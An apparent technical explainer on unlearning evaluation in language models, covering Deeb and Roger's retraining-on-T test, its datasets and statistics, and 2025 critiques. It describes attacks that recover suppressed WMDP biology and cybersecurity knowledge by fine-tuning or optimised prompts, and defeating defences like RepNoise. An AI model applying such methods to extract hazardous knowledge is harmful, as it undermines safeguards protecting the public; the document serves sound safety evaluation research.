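Their definition of removal concerns the weights, not the answers that the model gives. For the question of whether the WHO dates from 1948 or 1949, it is

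I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

which means that the unlearned weights, U(θ), contain no information about the year, Y. The weights would differ a little between two training runs anyway, because training involves chance, but none of the difference may depend on the year.

Mutual information, I, is the amount by which seeing the weights reduces uncertainty about the year:

I(U(θ); Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ)).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the year before anyone looks at the weights. If the two years are equally likely, it is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(Y | U(θ)) is the uncertainty that remains after looking at them. If the weights contain no information about the year, the remaining uncertainty is still 1 bit and the difference is 0. If they determine the year completely, the remaining uncertainty is 0 and the difference is 1 bit.

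Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, since that would require many models from each world. But a successful guess sets a lower limit. If someone with the weights can name the right year with probability p, then

I(U(θ); Y) ≥ 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The limit is 0 at p = 0.5, which is pure guessing, about 0.19 bits at p = 0.75, and 1 bit at p = 1. Accurate guessing proves that the weights contain information, but inaccurate guessing doesn't prove that they contain none, because the guesser may have used a poor method.

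The formula also gives 1 bit at p = 0. A model that always gives the wrong one of two years still contains the date, because anyone who notices the pattern can choose the other year. Very low accuracy on a two-option test is therefore a sign of hidden knowledge. The discussion under Roger's post about the paper, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, includes a similar case. If a developer replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, an attacker could recover the facts by swapping the answers.

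This is a stricter standard than most unlearning research had used. In the post, Roger explains that earlier work aimed for models that resist probes and jailbreaks, so a new jailbreak might still extract the information. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require complete removal, because information that is hard enough to reach could be safe in practice. But they argue that resistance to jailbreaks is difficult to measure and that researchers have overestimated it before. That seems a good reason to test for removal when outsiders have the weights, since they can try new attacks for as long as they like.

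### T, V and the attacker's best score

To estimate whether information remains, Deeb and Roger start with a list of facts that the model knows and the developer wants to remove. Each fact must be practically impossible to guess, even for someone who has all the other facts on the list and the rest of the training data. The examiner then randomly splits the list into T, which the attacker receives, and V, which the attacker tries to recover.

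A standard identity in information theory explains why the condition matters. Let Y now be the answer to one question in V. The attacker has the unlearned weights and T, and the information about Y in the two together is

I(U(θ), T; Y) = I(T; Y) + I(U(θ); Y | T).

The first term on the right is leakage, the information T alone gives about the answer. The second is the information the weights add beyond T. No attack can extract more than the total. If leakage is zero, a score on V that is clearly above chance must come from the weights. Otherwise the score mixes the two terms, and the examiner cannot separate them without a never-taught control.

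The second term includes clues that are useful only when combined with T, such as a retained link between the years of the WHO's founding and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Deeb and Roger therefore consider the rest of the training data when they decide whether two facts are independent, because comparing the wording of the two questions would not reveal this link.

They state the developer's goal as a contest with the attacker:

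U* = argmin_U max_Attack E_(V,T)∼splits [ Accuracy_V( Attack_T( U_T∪V(θ) ) ) ].

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

1. The developer takes the original weights θ and unlearns all the facts in both T and V, which gives U_T∪V(θ).
2. The attacker modifies the unlearned model, using only its weights and the facts in T.
3. The examiner measures the accuracy of the resulting model on V.
4. The examiner averages this accuracy over different ways of dividing the facts, which is the meaning of E.
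5. The attacker chooses the attack with the highest average, and the developer chooses the unlearning method U* that makes this highest average as low as possible.

Suppose accuracy on V after unlearning with method A is 30% following one attack and 65% following a second, while for method B it is 45% and 50%. An examiner who tries only the first attack would conclude that A is better. By this formula B is better, because its highest accuracy after either attack is 50%, compared with 65% for A.

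The test works only if the developer unlearns both T and V. If the developer unlearned only T, the model would still answer questions about V, so there would be nothing to recover. If the developer unlearned only V, the model would already answer questions about T, so further training on T would do little to undo the suppression of V. When the developer applies the same method to both, an attack that restores the model's answers about T may also restore its answers about V. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) hypothesizes that this happens because current methods add a single shared mechanism that inhibits the knowledge in certain contexts, so disabling it for some facts disables it for the rest.

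The attacker must not see V, because training on V would teach the model the answers again. This split also resembles a realistic threat, in which someone has found part of the hazardous material and wants the model to supply the rest.

Deeb and Roger tested one main attack, Retraining on T (RTT), which fine-tunes the unlearned model on T. The formula uses the best possible attack, so accuracy after RTT is only a lower bound on the accuracy that attack would reach. High accuracy on V is therefore strong evidence that information remains, while accuracy near chance makes removal more likely but doesn't prove it. The discussion under Roger's post gives the extreme case of a model that resists fine-tuning and reveals the hazardous facts only when a prompt contains a secret password. The test would miss those facts even though they were still in the weights.

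### Four sets of facts

Deeb and Roger wanted datasets of facts that share little information, that the model already knows from pretraining, and that resemble what developers want to unlearn in practice. No dataset had all three properties to the same degree, so they used four datasets.

| Dataset | Content | How T and V are separated | Retain set | How the model learned the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
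| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Random split | Educational web pages | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Academic and general knowledge | Whole subject categories | Other MMLU categories | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Proxy questions on biology and cybersecurity | Random split after deleting near-duplicates | Educational web pages | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Random split | Some MMLU categories | Fine-tuning |

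Years asks when an event happened and offers four dates. For the accession of Juan Carlos I, the options are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, so a rough sense of the period is not enough. A random split is reasonable if the events are unrelated, but it would fail for two events that the model connects. For example, Francisco Franco died in November 1975, and Juan Carlos became king two days later. If one event were in T and the other in V, a model that knew their order could work out the second date from the first.

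Of the four splits, only MMLU's keeps whole subjects apart. Deeb and Roger count 58 subjects in the benchmark (Łucki and colleagues count 57) and merged them into ten broader categories that share little information. They used four categories as T, one as V and the other five as the retain set. A question about the electrical resistance in a measuring instrument might therefore be in T while one about an American president's leadership style is in V, and learning one answer does not help with the other.

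This is a true grouped split, with groups much larger than single documents. Two textbooks on the same subject would fall on the same side even if nobody had noticed that they state the same fact. The drawback is that V is a single category. Deeb and Roger ran the attack with two choices of V, so their MMLU result depends on two categories, however many questions each contains. Their paper does not list the ten categories, so it is harder to judge how separate they are. MMLU also consists largely of ordinary academic knowledge, which few developers would want to remove.

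Random Birthdays gives the strongest reason to expect independence. A program generates names and assigns each a random year of birth, so one person's birth year carries no information about another's. Deeb and Roger took the idea from TOFU. Random Birthdays was the only dataset for which they reported a never-taught control. Its weakness is that no pretrained model knows the facts, so Deeb and Roger first had to fine-tune the model on them. A model may store such facts differently from those it learned in pretraining, and unlearning may affect the two kinds differently.

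### How WMDP-Deduped was made

WMDP is the closest of the four to the intended use of unlearning, but Deeb and Roger could not safely split its original questions into training and test sets. Many of the cybersecurity questions test a skill instead of a fact, such as working out what a piece of code does. Practicing a skill on one question can help with another even if the answers differ, as with "What is 17 × 23?" and "What is 19 × 21?" WMDP also contains pairs of questions that test the same information in almost the same words.

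They removed the skill questions by searching for standard phrases such as "What is the output". To find near-duplicates, they used an OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-large, to make embeddings of the questions and answers, and compared these by cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, this is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a as a vector. The value is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Deeb and Roger compared questions and answers separately, with a threshold of 0.7 for cybersecurity and 0.6 for biology. The lower threshold is stricter, because it treats less similar questions as duplicates.

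They then read pairs that fell just below the thresholds and judged that they did not seem to concern the same facts. This is a sensible check, since the pairs just below a threshold are the most similar ones left, but it cannot detect questions that share a fact but are worded very differently. They left out the chemistry questions, partly for simplicity and partly because WMDP's creators had concentrated on unlearning biology and cybersecurity.

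Deeb and Roger deleted near-duplicates from the original 3,260 questions to make WMDP-Deduped, then randomly divided the 785 that remained (24%) into five folds of 157. They did not group the questions by source document, so if two questions from the same scientific paper are worded differently enough to both remain, the random split can put one in T and the other in V.

The chance that this happens to a surviving pair is high. With four folds in T and one in V, a question in V has 784 possible partners, of which 628 are in T. If it has one surviving sibling, the probability that the sibling is in T is

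628/784 ≈ 80%.

With two surviving siblings, the probability that at least one is in T rises to about 96%. Most such siblings may be harmless, but the number that aren't is unknown because WMDP-Deduped has no record of sources and no never-taught control. WMDP-Deduped's random split is therefore weaker evidence than MMLU's subject split, even though its content is more relevant to safety.

Removing skill questions also limits what the test covers. Deeb and Roger say that it does not evaluate the unlearning of capabilities such as programming, because a capability is hard to divide into independent parts. Roger is more optimistic in his post, arguing that most skills depend on information that a developer could remove in the same way, such as Python syntax. A commenter on the post doubts this and points to research suggesting that models use different internal circuits for skills and for arbitrary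 facts. Even if Roger is right, an examiner would still have to find pieces of Python syntax that a model cannot infer from the others.

### Running the attack

Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for most of their experiments. They tried RMU and two other unlearning methods. Gradient Difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, by minimising

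Loss = −Loss_forget + α · Loss_retain.

A larger α protects other knowledge better but weakens the unlearning. The other method, Random Incorrect Answer, trains the model on sentences that state each wrong option as if it were true. In the main comparison, the strength of each method was adjusted so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5% of its original value, because a developer could otherwise remove knowledge by ruining the whole model.

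They used GPT-4o to rewrite each multiple-choice question as plain statements, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975", and used these statements as the forget set. The attack and the final test used the multiple-choice questions. The change of format guards against crediting a method with removing knowledge when it only stops the model from answering one kind of question.

For each attack, they fine-tuned the unlearned model on the 628 questions in T for six epochs and tested it on the 157 in V after each epoch. They repeated this at six learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, doubling from 0.0000001 to 0.0000032. They also compared training targets and found that RTT recovered most when the model learned to predict the question, the letter and the text of the answer, rather than only the letter. They did this for two choices of V and averaged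 the results.

This test gives the attacker four fifths of the facts, which is far more than most real attackers would have and far more than the handful of articles that Hu and colleagues used. That is appropriate for testing whether information remains, because an attack with too little data could miss it. But it makes the result less useful for estimating how much effort a real attacker would need.

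Deeb and Roger made a more debatable choice when they reported the best accuracy across epochs and learning rates. They chose the best checkpoint by its score on V, which a real attacker could not do without already knowing the answers. The search fits the formula, which uses the strongest attack, and it keeps a poorly suited learning rate from distorting the result for one method. But taking the highest score also inflates accuracy by chance. Six epochs at six learning rates give 36 scores, and if these were independent, the highest score of a model that only guesses would average about 32%. Scores from the same run tend to move together, so the true effect is smaller. Still, selection could explain most or all of the small margin by which the never-taught control beat chance on Random Birthdays. An examiner could avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint on one held-out fold and reporting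 its accuracy on another.

To compare methods, Deeb and Roger calculated a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT / accuracy on V of the original model after RTT.

The original model goes through the same fine-tuning, so both models have practised the format and both scores benefit from choosing the best checkpoint. This makes the comparison fairer than dividing by the original model's accuracy before RTT. But the recovery rate does not fall to zero when no knowledge remains, because a model can still guess. If the original model scores 70% after RTT and the unlearned model scores 25% by guessing, the recovery rate is 36%. Deeb and Roger found rates above 88% for every method they tested on facts from pretraining.

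## What the first independent-facts test found, and the duplicate names that changed one result

RTT recovered most of the knowledge the model had learned in pretraining. Recovery rates stayed above 88% for the historical dates, the academic subjects and the WMDP-Deduped questions, with accuracy on retained knowledge down by no more than 5%. Deeb and Roger found similar results with models other than Llama 3 8B and concluded that unlearning had hidden most of the information rather than removing it.

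Gradient Difference lowers the probability the model assigns to the facts, RMU disturbs the model's activations, and Random Incorrect Answer trains the model on false versions of the facts. Before the attack, Gradient Difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the facts much more than Random Incorrect Answer did. After the attack, accuracy was close to its original level for all three methods.

The recovery rate alone would hide that difference. Suppose a weak method lowers accuracy from 70% to 60%, and RTT then changes neither model's score. The recovery rate is 60/70, or 86%, although the attack recovered nothing. Readers therefore also need the accuracy before the attack to see how much there was to recover.

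Random Incorrect Answer also has a weakness in principle. For the year Juan Carlos I became king, it trains the model on the three wrong options, 1971, 1973 and 1978, but never on the correct one, 1975. An attacker who knows the method and the four options could look for the year that training left out. The weights therefore depend on the right answer even if the model never gives it, and the definition of complete removal rules out that dependence.

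Leakage could explain part of the recovery on WMDP-Deduped, because nobody knows how many of its questions share a source. But it doesn't explain the whole pattern well, because recovery was about as high on MMLU, where the split kept broad subjects apart, and on the exact dates of unrelated events, which reveal little about one another. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* later objected that some evaluations add information to the model. RTT does this too, but on these two datasets very little of that information concerns the held-out answers.

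### Stronger unlearning and other models

To test whether the methods failed only because they had to protect other knowledge, Deeb and Roger allowed accuracy on that knowledge to fall by up to 10%, 30% and 100%. On the historical dates, they also varied the weight that RMU gives to the retain set from 0 to 1,000, where a lower weight means stronger unlearning.

Accuracy on the dates fell before accuracy on retained knowledge dropped much, so an ordinary test would have suggested that RMU could remove the dates with little damage to other knowledge. RTT still recovered them. Even when unlearning was strong enough to push retained accuracy down to 25%, the level of guessing, accuracy on the held-out dates was high after the attack. Fine-tuning presumably repaired the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but it could not have supplied held-out dates that were missing from the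 weights, so those dates must have survived unlearning.

When unlearning included no protection for retained knowledge, RTT often recovered the facts. Where it did not, it is unclear whether unlearning had removed the facts or had damaged the model too much for six epochs of fine-tuning to repair, but a developer could not use the model in either case.

To check whether they had simply applied the methods badly, Deeb and Roger also ran RTT on a model they had not unlearned themselves, the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU and released. RTT on WMDP-Deduped recovered most of the accuracy that the model had lost. Since RMU's own developers had chosen the settings, poor implementation is not a convincing explanation. The test was possible only because the weights were public, and Deeb and Roger recommend that developers release both their unlearned models and their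 code.

RepNoise (representation noising) is harder to test because it is designed to stop harmful fine-tuning from working, so it could defeat RTT without removing any information. RTT still recovered the information. Roger has pointed out that RepNoise fails if the attacker chooses the learning rate well, and that another defence against fine-tuning fails against LoRA, a common technique that trains a small number of added weights instead of the full model. An examiner who tries only one learning rate and one kind of fine-tuning could therefore wrongly conclude that a method removed the information.

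The wider search requires 12 fine-tuning runs for each unlearned model (six learning rates times two choices of V), while an ordinary benchmark score requires none.

### Unlearning in the format of the test

Deeb and Roger had unlearned plain statements but tested with multiple-choice questions, so they also checked how much this difference in format affected the results. They unlearned WMDP-Deduped in several formats, again limiting the loss of retained accuracy to 5%.

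The plain statements gave the best balance across methods. Gradient Difference did best when the forget set, the attack and the test all used multiple-choice questions and the unlearning loss counted only the words of the answer. RMU had no equivalent setup because it changes activations in the middle of the model and has no loss on particular words of the answer. RMU did better than Gradient Difference when the forget set covered related material that did not necessarily include the tested facts. The paper's tentative explanation is that RMU's effect spreads further beyond its training examples.

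The shared question format can explain the result for Gradient Difference. If the forget set includes a multiple-choice question about when the WHO began, and training penalises the letter next to 1948, the model is trained to avoid the same response that the examiner will count. It isn't trained to avoid the sentence "The WHO dates from 1948", so it might still write that in an essay. The experiment didn't check this, because every test used multiple-choice questions, but the possibility is a reason to distrust a low score when the training and test formats match. An examiner can address this by testing the held-out facts in a format that the developer did not use.

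Roger thinks the choice of format mostly did not change the conclusions. However, the experiment covered only one dataset, the one whose questions are most likely to share sources.

### Facts that the model learned by fine-tuning

The invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, gave a very different result. The table gives the recovery rates.

| Unlearning method | Facts from pretraining | Invented birthdays |
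|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | Above 88% | Below 35% |
| Random Incorrect Answer | Above 88% | Below 35% |
| RMU | Above 88% | High |

The recovery was smaller than the 35% figure suggests. The original model cannot score above 100%, so a recovery rate below 35% means that the unlearned model scored below 35% on the held-out birthdays. Guessing gives 25%, and a control model that was never taught the birthdays scored 31.2%. After two of the three methods, the unlearned model was therefore at most a few points better than the control. The attack could have missed some remaining knowledge, but these scores are about as close to showing removal as this test allows.

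Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which further training can easily reverse. Earlier research had found such changes easy to undo, but Deeb and Roger note that they tried only one dataset of this kind. Other evidence that a fact's history matters comes from *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026), which reports that varying how models learn facts affects how well unlearning works.

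RMU's high recovery rate complicates the explanation, because the birthdays were just as new to the model in that experiment but still came back. Gradient Difference and Random Incorrect Answer train directly on statements about the birthdays, so they may have overwritten the recent changes, while RMU may have disturbed the activations and left those changes in place. If so, a fact disappears only when it is easy to overwrite and the method overwrites it.

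The invented birthdays also differ from the other facts in being random. One reader of the paper suggested that a model has to memorise each random birthday in isolation, which could make the birthdays easier to erase and leave no connections through which training on some could revive others. Roger thought this plausible but less likely. Exact historical years are also fairly isolated facts, so if the reader were right, they should have been harder to recover than WMDP or MMLU answers, but they were not. He also noted that models memorise arbitrary strings such as phone numbers from pretraining.

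Nobody has tested the two explanations by comparing the same facts learned in both ways. A researcher could include invented birthdays in the pretraining data of a small model, fine-tune a second model on the same birthdays, and try to unlearn them from both. If only the fine-tuned birthdays disappeared, the cause would be how the model learned them rather than their randomness.

For now, the result weakens any claim of removal based only on invented facts. That includes claims based on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, because its users also teach the facts by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend testing on knowledge from pretraining, even though it is harder to show that those facts are independent.

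### The duplicate names

An earlier version of the preprint reported the opposite result for the birthdays, with RTT recovering the information after unlearning. It stated that all recovery rates exceeded 88% and made no exception for fine-tuned facts.

The program that generated the names had repeated a few of them, with a different birthday each time. Deeb and Roger did not notice this until a reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, asked about duplicate names. They replaced the duplicates with unique pairs of names and birthdays and reran the experiments. RTT could no longer recover most of the information after Gradient Difference or Random Incorrect Answer. The results on the other three datasets did not change. Deeb and Roger announced the mistake, revised the paper and added a note on its history.

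A name repeated across T and V would tend to lower the score on V rather than give away its answers, even though it looks like a shared source. Suppose the list contained two people called Anna Berg, one born in 1936 and the other in 1965. If the first was in T and the second in V, fine-tuning taught the model to answer 1936 to a question whose right answer was 1965.

The duplicates were also too few. With 628 facts in T and 157 in V, the probability that a random split separates a given pair is

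2 × (157/785) × (628/784) ≈ 32%.

If there were ten such pairs, about three would have one member on each side. Even if T had revealed the right answers to three questions in V, accuracy would have risen by at most 3/157, or 1.9 points. If the original model scored 90% after RTT, a fall in the recovery rate from 88% to 35% would mean a fall in accuracy from 79% to about 32%. Leakage could produce a gap of that size only by revealing about 75 of the 157 answers.

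If the duplicates caused the earlier result, they must have done so in some other way. Two conflicting birthdays for one name may have changed how the model stored the whole list during the first fine-tuning, or interfered with unlearning. Replacing the duplicates also added new names to the dataset and required a new round of training, so their removal was not quite the only difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Roger reports that the new result was consistent across several rounds of fine-tuning and unlearning.

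To find the cause, a researcher could put the same few duplicates back entirely within T, entirely within V, or divided between them. If recovery returned only when they were divided, the cause would be the link between T and V. If it returned in every case, the cause would be in the data used to teach and unlearn the facts.

Grouping the split by name would have kept each pair on one side, but the conflicting birthdays would have remained in the training data and the forget set. A never-taught control might not have revealed the error either, because the duplicates gave it no right answers to learn. A search for repeated names before the first fine-tuning would have found the duplicates.

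The case shows that such a result can be fragile. A small number of repeated entities coincided with a reversal for two of the three methods, and the problem was not visible in the accuracy scores. An examiner should count repeated names, places and documents across the whole dataset and rerun the test without them, even when they seem too few to matter.

### How much luck could explain in the control

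The control, which was never taught the facts, scored about six points above chance. Picking the best checkpoint inflates that score, and a calculation shows that luck could explain the whole difference.

A score of 31.2% corresponds to 49 right answers out of 157. A guesser expects 39.25, with a standard deviation of

√(157 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 5.4.

The probability of at least 49 right answers in a single test is about 5%. But in the main experiments of Deeb and Roger, the best score comes from up to 36. If the control had the same choice and the scores were independent, the probability that at least one of them reached 31.2% would be

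1 − (1 − 0.047)³⁶ ≈ 82%.

The scores are related, so the true probability is lower. The table shows how the result depends on how many independent scores the search is equivalent to.

| Equivalent number of independent scores | Average best score of a guesser | Probability that the best score is at least 31.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 5% |
| 6 | 29.4% | 25% |
| 12 | 30.6% | 44% |
| 36 | 32.3% | 82% |

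At 6 or more, the control's result is unremarkable. Selecting checkpoints could account for the whole excess, so 31.2% is no reason to think that some birthdays can be inferred from others.

It does not rule out leakage, because a leak of two or three points would be undetectable among swings of this size. A leak that small hardly matters for the facts from pretraining, since it could not produce a recovery rate of 88%. It matters more for the birthdays, where the unlearned models scored below 35% and the remaining gap is similar in size to the uncertainty.

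### Removing guesses from the recovery rate

Lucky guesses also inflate the recovery rate. If the original model scores 62% after RTT, an unlearned model that retains none of the knowledge and scores 25% by guessing still gets a recovery rate of 25/62, or 40%. If the examiner also picks the best of 36 independent scores, the selected score averages about 32%, and the recovery rate rises to 52%. A reader could easily conclude that half of the knowledge had survived.

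Deeb and Roger do not correct for this, but a correction follows from a simple assumption. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and gets a share c of the others right by guessing. Its accuracy is

A = k + (1 − k)c, which gives k = (A − c) / (1 − c).

Dividing the unlearned model's k by the original model's k removes the term 1 − c and leaves

Corrected recovery = (accuracy of unlearned model − c) / (accuracy of original model − c),

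with both accuracies measured on V after RTT. The result is 0 if the unlearned model only guesses and 1 if it does as well as the original. For c, the best choice is the score of a never-taught control after the same fine-tuning and the same selection of checkpoints, because that score also includes any gain from leakage, format and luck. Without a control, an examiner can use 25% for questions with four options.

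The next table applies the correction to a recovery rate of 88%, the lower limit for facts from pretraining. The last column uses 32% for c, a pessimistic allowance for the choice of checkpoint.

| Original model after RTT | Unlearned model after RTT | Corrected recovery, c = 25% | Corrected recovery, c = 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.0% | 76% | 67% |
| 62% | 54.6% | 80% | 75% |
| 80% | 70.4% | 83% | 80% |
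| 95% | 83.6% | 84% | 82% |

The main finding holds after the correction, since at least two thirds of the knowledge comes back in every row. The correction changes low recovery rates much more. If the original model scored 95% on the birthdays and an unlearned model 33%, the uncorrected recovery rate would be 35%. The corrected rate would be 11% with c at 25%, and 3% with c at the control's 31.2%.

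The formula is less reliable when the original model scores close to c, because the denominator is small and a change of a few points changes the result a lot. It also treats every answer as either known or a pure guess. A model that can rule out two wrong options will guess right half the time, and the formula counts some of that partial knowledge as full knowledge.

A corrected rate also needs a margin of error. With 314 questions and accuracies of 62% and 54.6%, each accuracy has a margin of about 5.5 points. If the errors were independent and c were exactly 25%, the corrected recovery of 80% would have a margin of about 19 points. The true margin is probably smaller, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. An examiner can estimate it by resampling the questions, or groups of questions that share sources, and recalculating the corrected rate each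 time.

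## 2025: how a recovery test can overstate or understate what a model still knows

A recovery test overstates what a model still knows when the attack supplies some of the answers, and understates it when the attack fails to recover knowledge that is still in the weights. Researchers published clear examples of both errors in 2025.

### Tests that supply the answers

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* objects that evaluations can add information to a model. To support this, Zhili Feng, Yixuan Even Xu and colleagues ran a relearning attack on a model that had nothing to relearn. They generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 invented authors in TOFU, ten for each author. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on other questions from the set rose from a little under 50%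 to about 60%.

Feng and colleagues had expected no improvement because the questions concern different people. But there are ten questions per author, so the training and test questions concern different people only if each author's questions are all in the same set, and they do not report keeping them together. If they drew the training questions at random, then in all but the smallest run, most test questions were about an author who also appeared in the training questions.

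| Training questions | Probability that a test question has a sibling in training |
|---|---|
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 61% |
| 500 | 93% |

A question that reveals an author's birthplace could easily help a model answer another question about the language the author writes in. Grouping the split by author would prevent this.

Grouping would probably not remove the whole gain. Phi-1.5 got almost half of the questions right before any fine-tuning, although it had never seen the authors. Many of the wrong options must have been easy to rule out, and fine-tuning can make a model better at ruling them out whichever authors it trains on. Hu and colleagues' never-taught Phi-1.5 model never named a missing book when it had to write the title itself, which supports this explanation.

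A control model that was never taught the facts measures the gain from both causes, and using its score as the baseline would change the result here. Suppose that after the attack the original model scores 90% and an unlearned model scores 60%, while guessing scores 25%. The corrected recovery is then (60 − 25)/(90 − 25), or 54%. If the control also scores 60% and that replaces the 25% in the formula, the corrected recovery is zero. The Phi-1.5 experiment is in effect such a control, and it is a good reason to run one on every dataset, including those whose facts seem independent.

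Feng and colleagues cite one recovery that avoids this objection. After RMU unlearning, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned a model on five samples from the retain set, and its accuracy on WMDP biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five samples of other material could hardly have taught the model the answers to about 410 more questions out of 1,273.

Feng and colleagues propose a principle of "minimal information injection" and recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information an attack may put into the model. But a simple count of bits would make RTT look worse than it is. The answers to 628 four-option questions amount to 1,256 bits, but if the facts are independent, none of those bits is about the held-out questions. A single sentence stating a held-out answer would distort the test more than all 1,256 bits. A useful limit would therefore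 count only information about V, which a never-taught control estimates.

### What an optimised prompt can carry

An attack can also add information without changing the weights. Enhanced GCG is a program that searches for a string of tokens to put in front of a question so that an unlearned model answers it correctly. Łucki and colleagues optimised strings of 100 tokens on fewer than ten questions, and the unlearned model then got nearly 55% of the WMDP biology questions right. Feng and colleagues compared the information in those answers with the capacity of the string:

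answers: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

string: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

Here 1,300 is roughly the number of questions, 4 is the number of answer options for each question, and 32,000 is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The string is long enough to hold the answers, so Feng and colleagues conclude that the attack might have introduced the knowledge instead of reactivating it.

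But capacity is only an upper limit, and the search can put an answer into the string only if it has access to that answer. Let x be the string, D the sample questions used in the search, U(θ) the unlearned weights and Y a held-out answer. If the search uses nothing else, then

I(x; Y) ≤ I(D, U(θ); Y).

If the sample questions contain no information about Y, any information about Y in the string must depend on the model's weights. A successful attack is then good evidence that the knowledge survived, however long the string is. Enhanced GCG also uses the original model, which contains the hazardous knowledge, by steering the unlearned model's activations towards the original's. It compares the two models only on the sample questions, so this step probably leaks little about Y, but an examiner can rule out such a leak by keeping the original model out of the search.

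Feng and colleagues also tested directly whether a prompt can inject knowledge. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used seven of the questions to optimise a string on that model. Adding the string before the questions raised the accuracy of the same model without fine-tuning from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. That may be right, since the fine-tuned model had memorised every answer, but the string might instead have made a small model better at choosing a letter. Repeating the experiment with a model that had memorised shuffled answers would distinguish the two explanations, because a string from that model could improve the choice of letters but could not supply the right answers.

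### Different results from different answer formats

The same attack can look strong or weak depending on how the examiner reads the answers. One method takes the letter, from A to D, to which the model gives the highest probability. Another asks the model to write the answer out. Feng and colleagues compared the two on the WMDP biology questions:

| Model | Letter | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
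| Original | 64.4% | 59.7% |
| After RMU | 29.9% | 10.6% |
| After RMU, with the optimised string | 53.9% | 26.3% |

The string restored 70% of the lost accuracy when the model answered with a letter, but only 32% when it wrote out its answer. Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar gap between the letter answer and the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability. This second gap was widest for Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that trains a model to treat the forget set as responses to avoid.

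The ranking of unlearning methods can also depend on the form of the answer. In another test, Feng and colleagues took 100 biology questions and searched for a short string for each that would make the model answer correctly. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, they succeeded on 93% of questions after RMU and 86% after NPO, so NPO looked better. When it had to write the answer, they succeeded on 25% after RMU and 43% after NPO, so RMU looked better. The rate for the original model on this written version was 31%.

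They conclude that evaluators should test a model in the ways people will use it and report a table of results across formats. That is sensible advice for judging the risk from a model, but the formats do not count equally when the question is only whether the weights contain a fact. A model that can pick the right date from four options has some information about it, even if it cannot write the date unprompted. If a never-taught control stays near chance in the same format, one high score is enough to show that some of the knowledge remains, even if the model scores low in another format.

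The format of the fine-tuning data also affects how well an attack works. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two models, one unlearned with NPO on questions and the other unlearned with RMU on running text. Each tended to relearn from fewer samples when the fine-tuning data matched the format of its unlearning data. Because the two models differ in both method and format, we can learn little about the effect of either by comparing them. But an examiner who tries only one format could easily miss knowledge that the other would recover.

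### Facts hidden one by one

Deeb and Roger built a difficult case to test RTT, which might fail if unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the model.

They used invented birthdays and divided the model's layers into a lower and an upper half. First they froze the upper half and trained the lower half on the birthdays until the model got 98% of them right. Then they froze the lower half and ran Gradient Difference on the upper half. Because the lower half could not change, the birthdays had to remain there, whatever the model answered. They used other invented birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to suppress some people's birthdays and still give those of others.

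This took an extensive search for settings, and even the best settings needed several attempts. The final accuracy was 35% on the birthdays they wanted to hide and 82% on the others. RTT then quickly raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%, without repeated attempts, recovering 48 of the 63 lost points, or about three quarters.

The test is valuable because this model certainly still has the knowledge, so it shows whether the attack works. A never-taught control shows how high a model can score without the knowledge. In an earlier test, where Gradient Difference could change the whole model, Deeb and Roger recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy on invented birthdays. Since RTT can recover birthdays of this kind when they are still in the lower layers, that low recovery looks more like real removal than a weak attack.

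However, a model can hide facts about only some people without having a separate mechanism for each person. The upper layers could have learned to recognise any name on the forget list and suppress the answer in one common way, so RTT would only have to disable that one mechanism. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how far the result carries over to more natural cases of hidden knowledge.

### Unlearning in layers

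A method from May 2025 came closer to separate hiding. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Timothy Qian, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT tried to prevent relearning on some facts from bringing back the rest. They divide the forget set into folds and unlearn them cumulatively. With three folds, the steps are:

1. Unlearn A, while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B, while training it to keep C.
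3. Unlearn A, B and C.

Throughout, the method also trains the model to keep its knowledge of the ordinary retain set. It needs an existing technique, such as RMU, to do the unlearning in each step.

Qian and colleagues explain the intended effect in terms of inhibitors, mechanisms that suppress the model's answers on certain subjects. The first step has to create an inhibitor for A alone, because the model must still answer questions about B and C. Later steps can add inhibitors that cover several folds. An attacker who then relearns B disables every inhibitor that affects B, but the one for A alone stays in place and should act as a barrier to recovering A. Relearning A disables all the inhibitors that affect A, including those it shares with B, so there should be no such barrier to recovering B.

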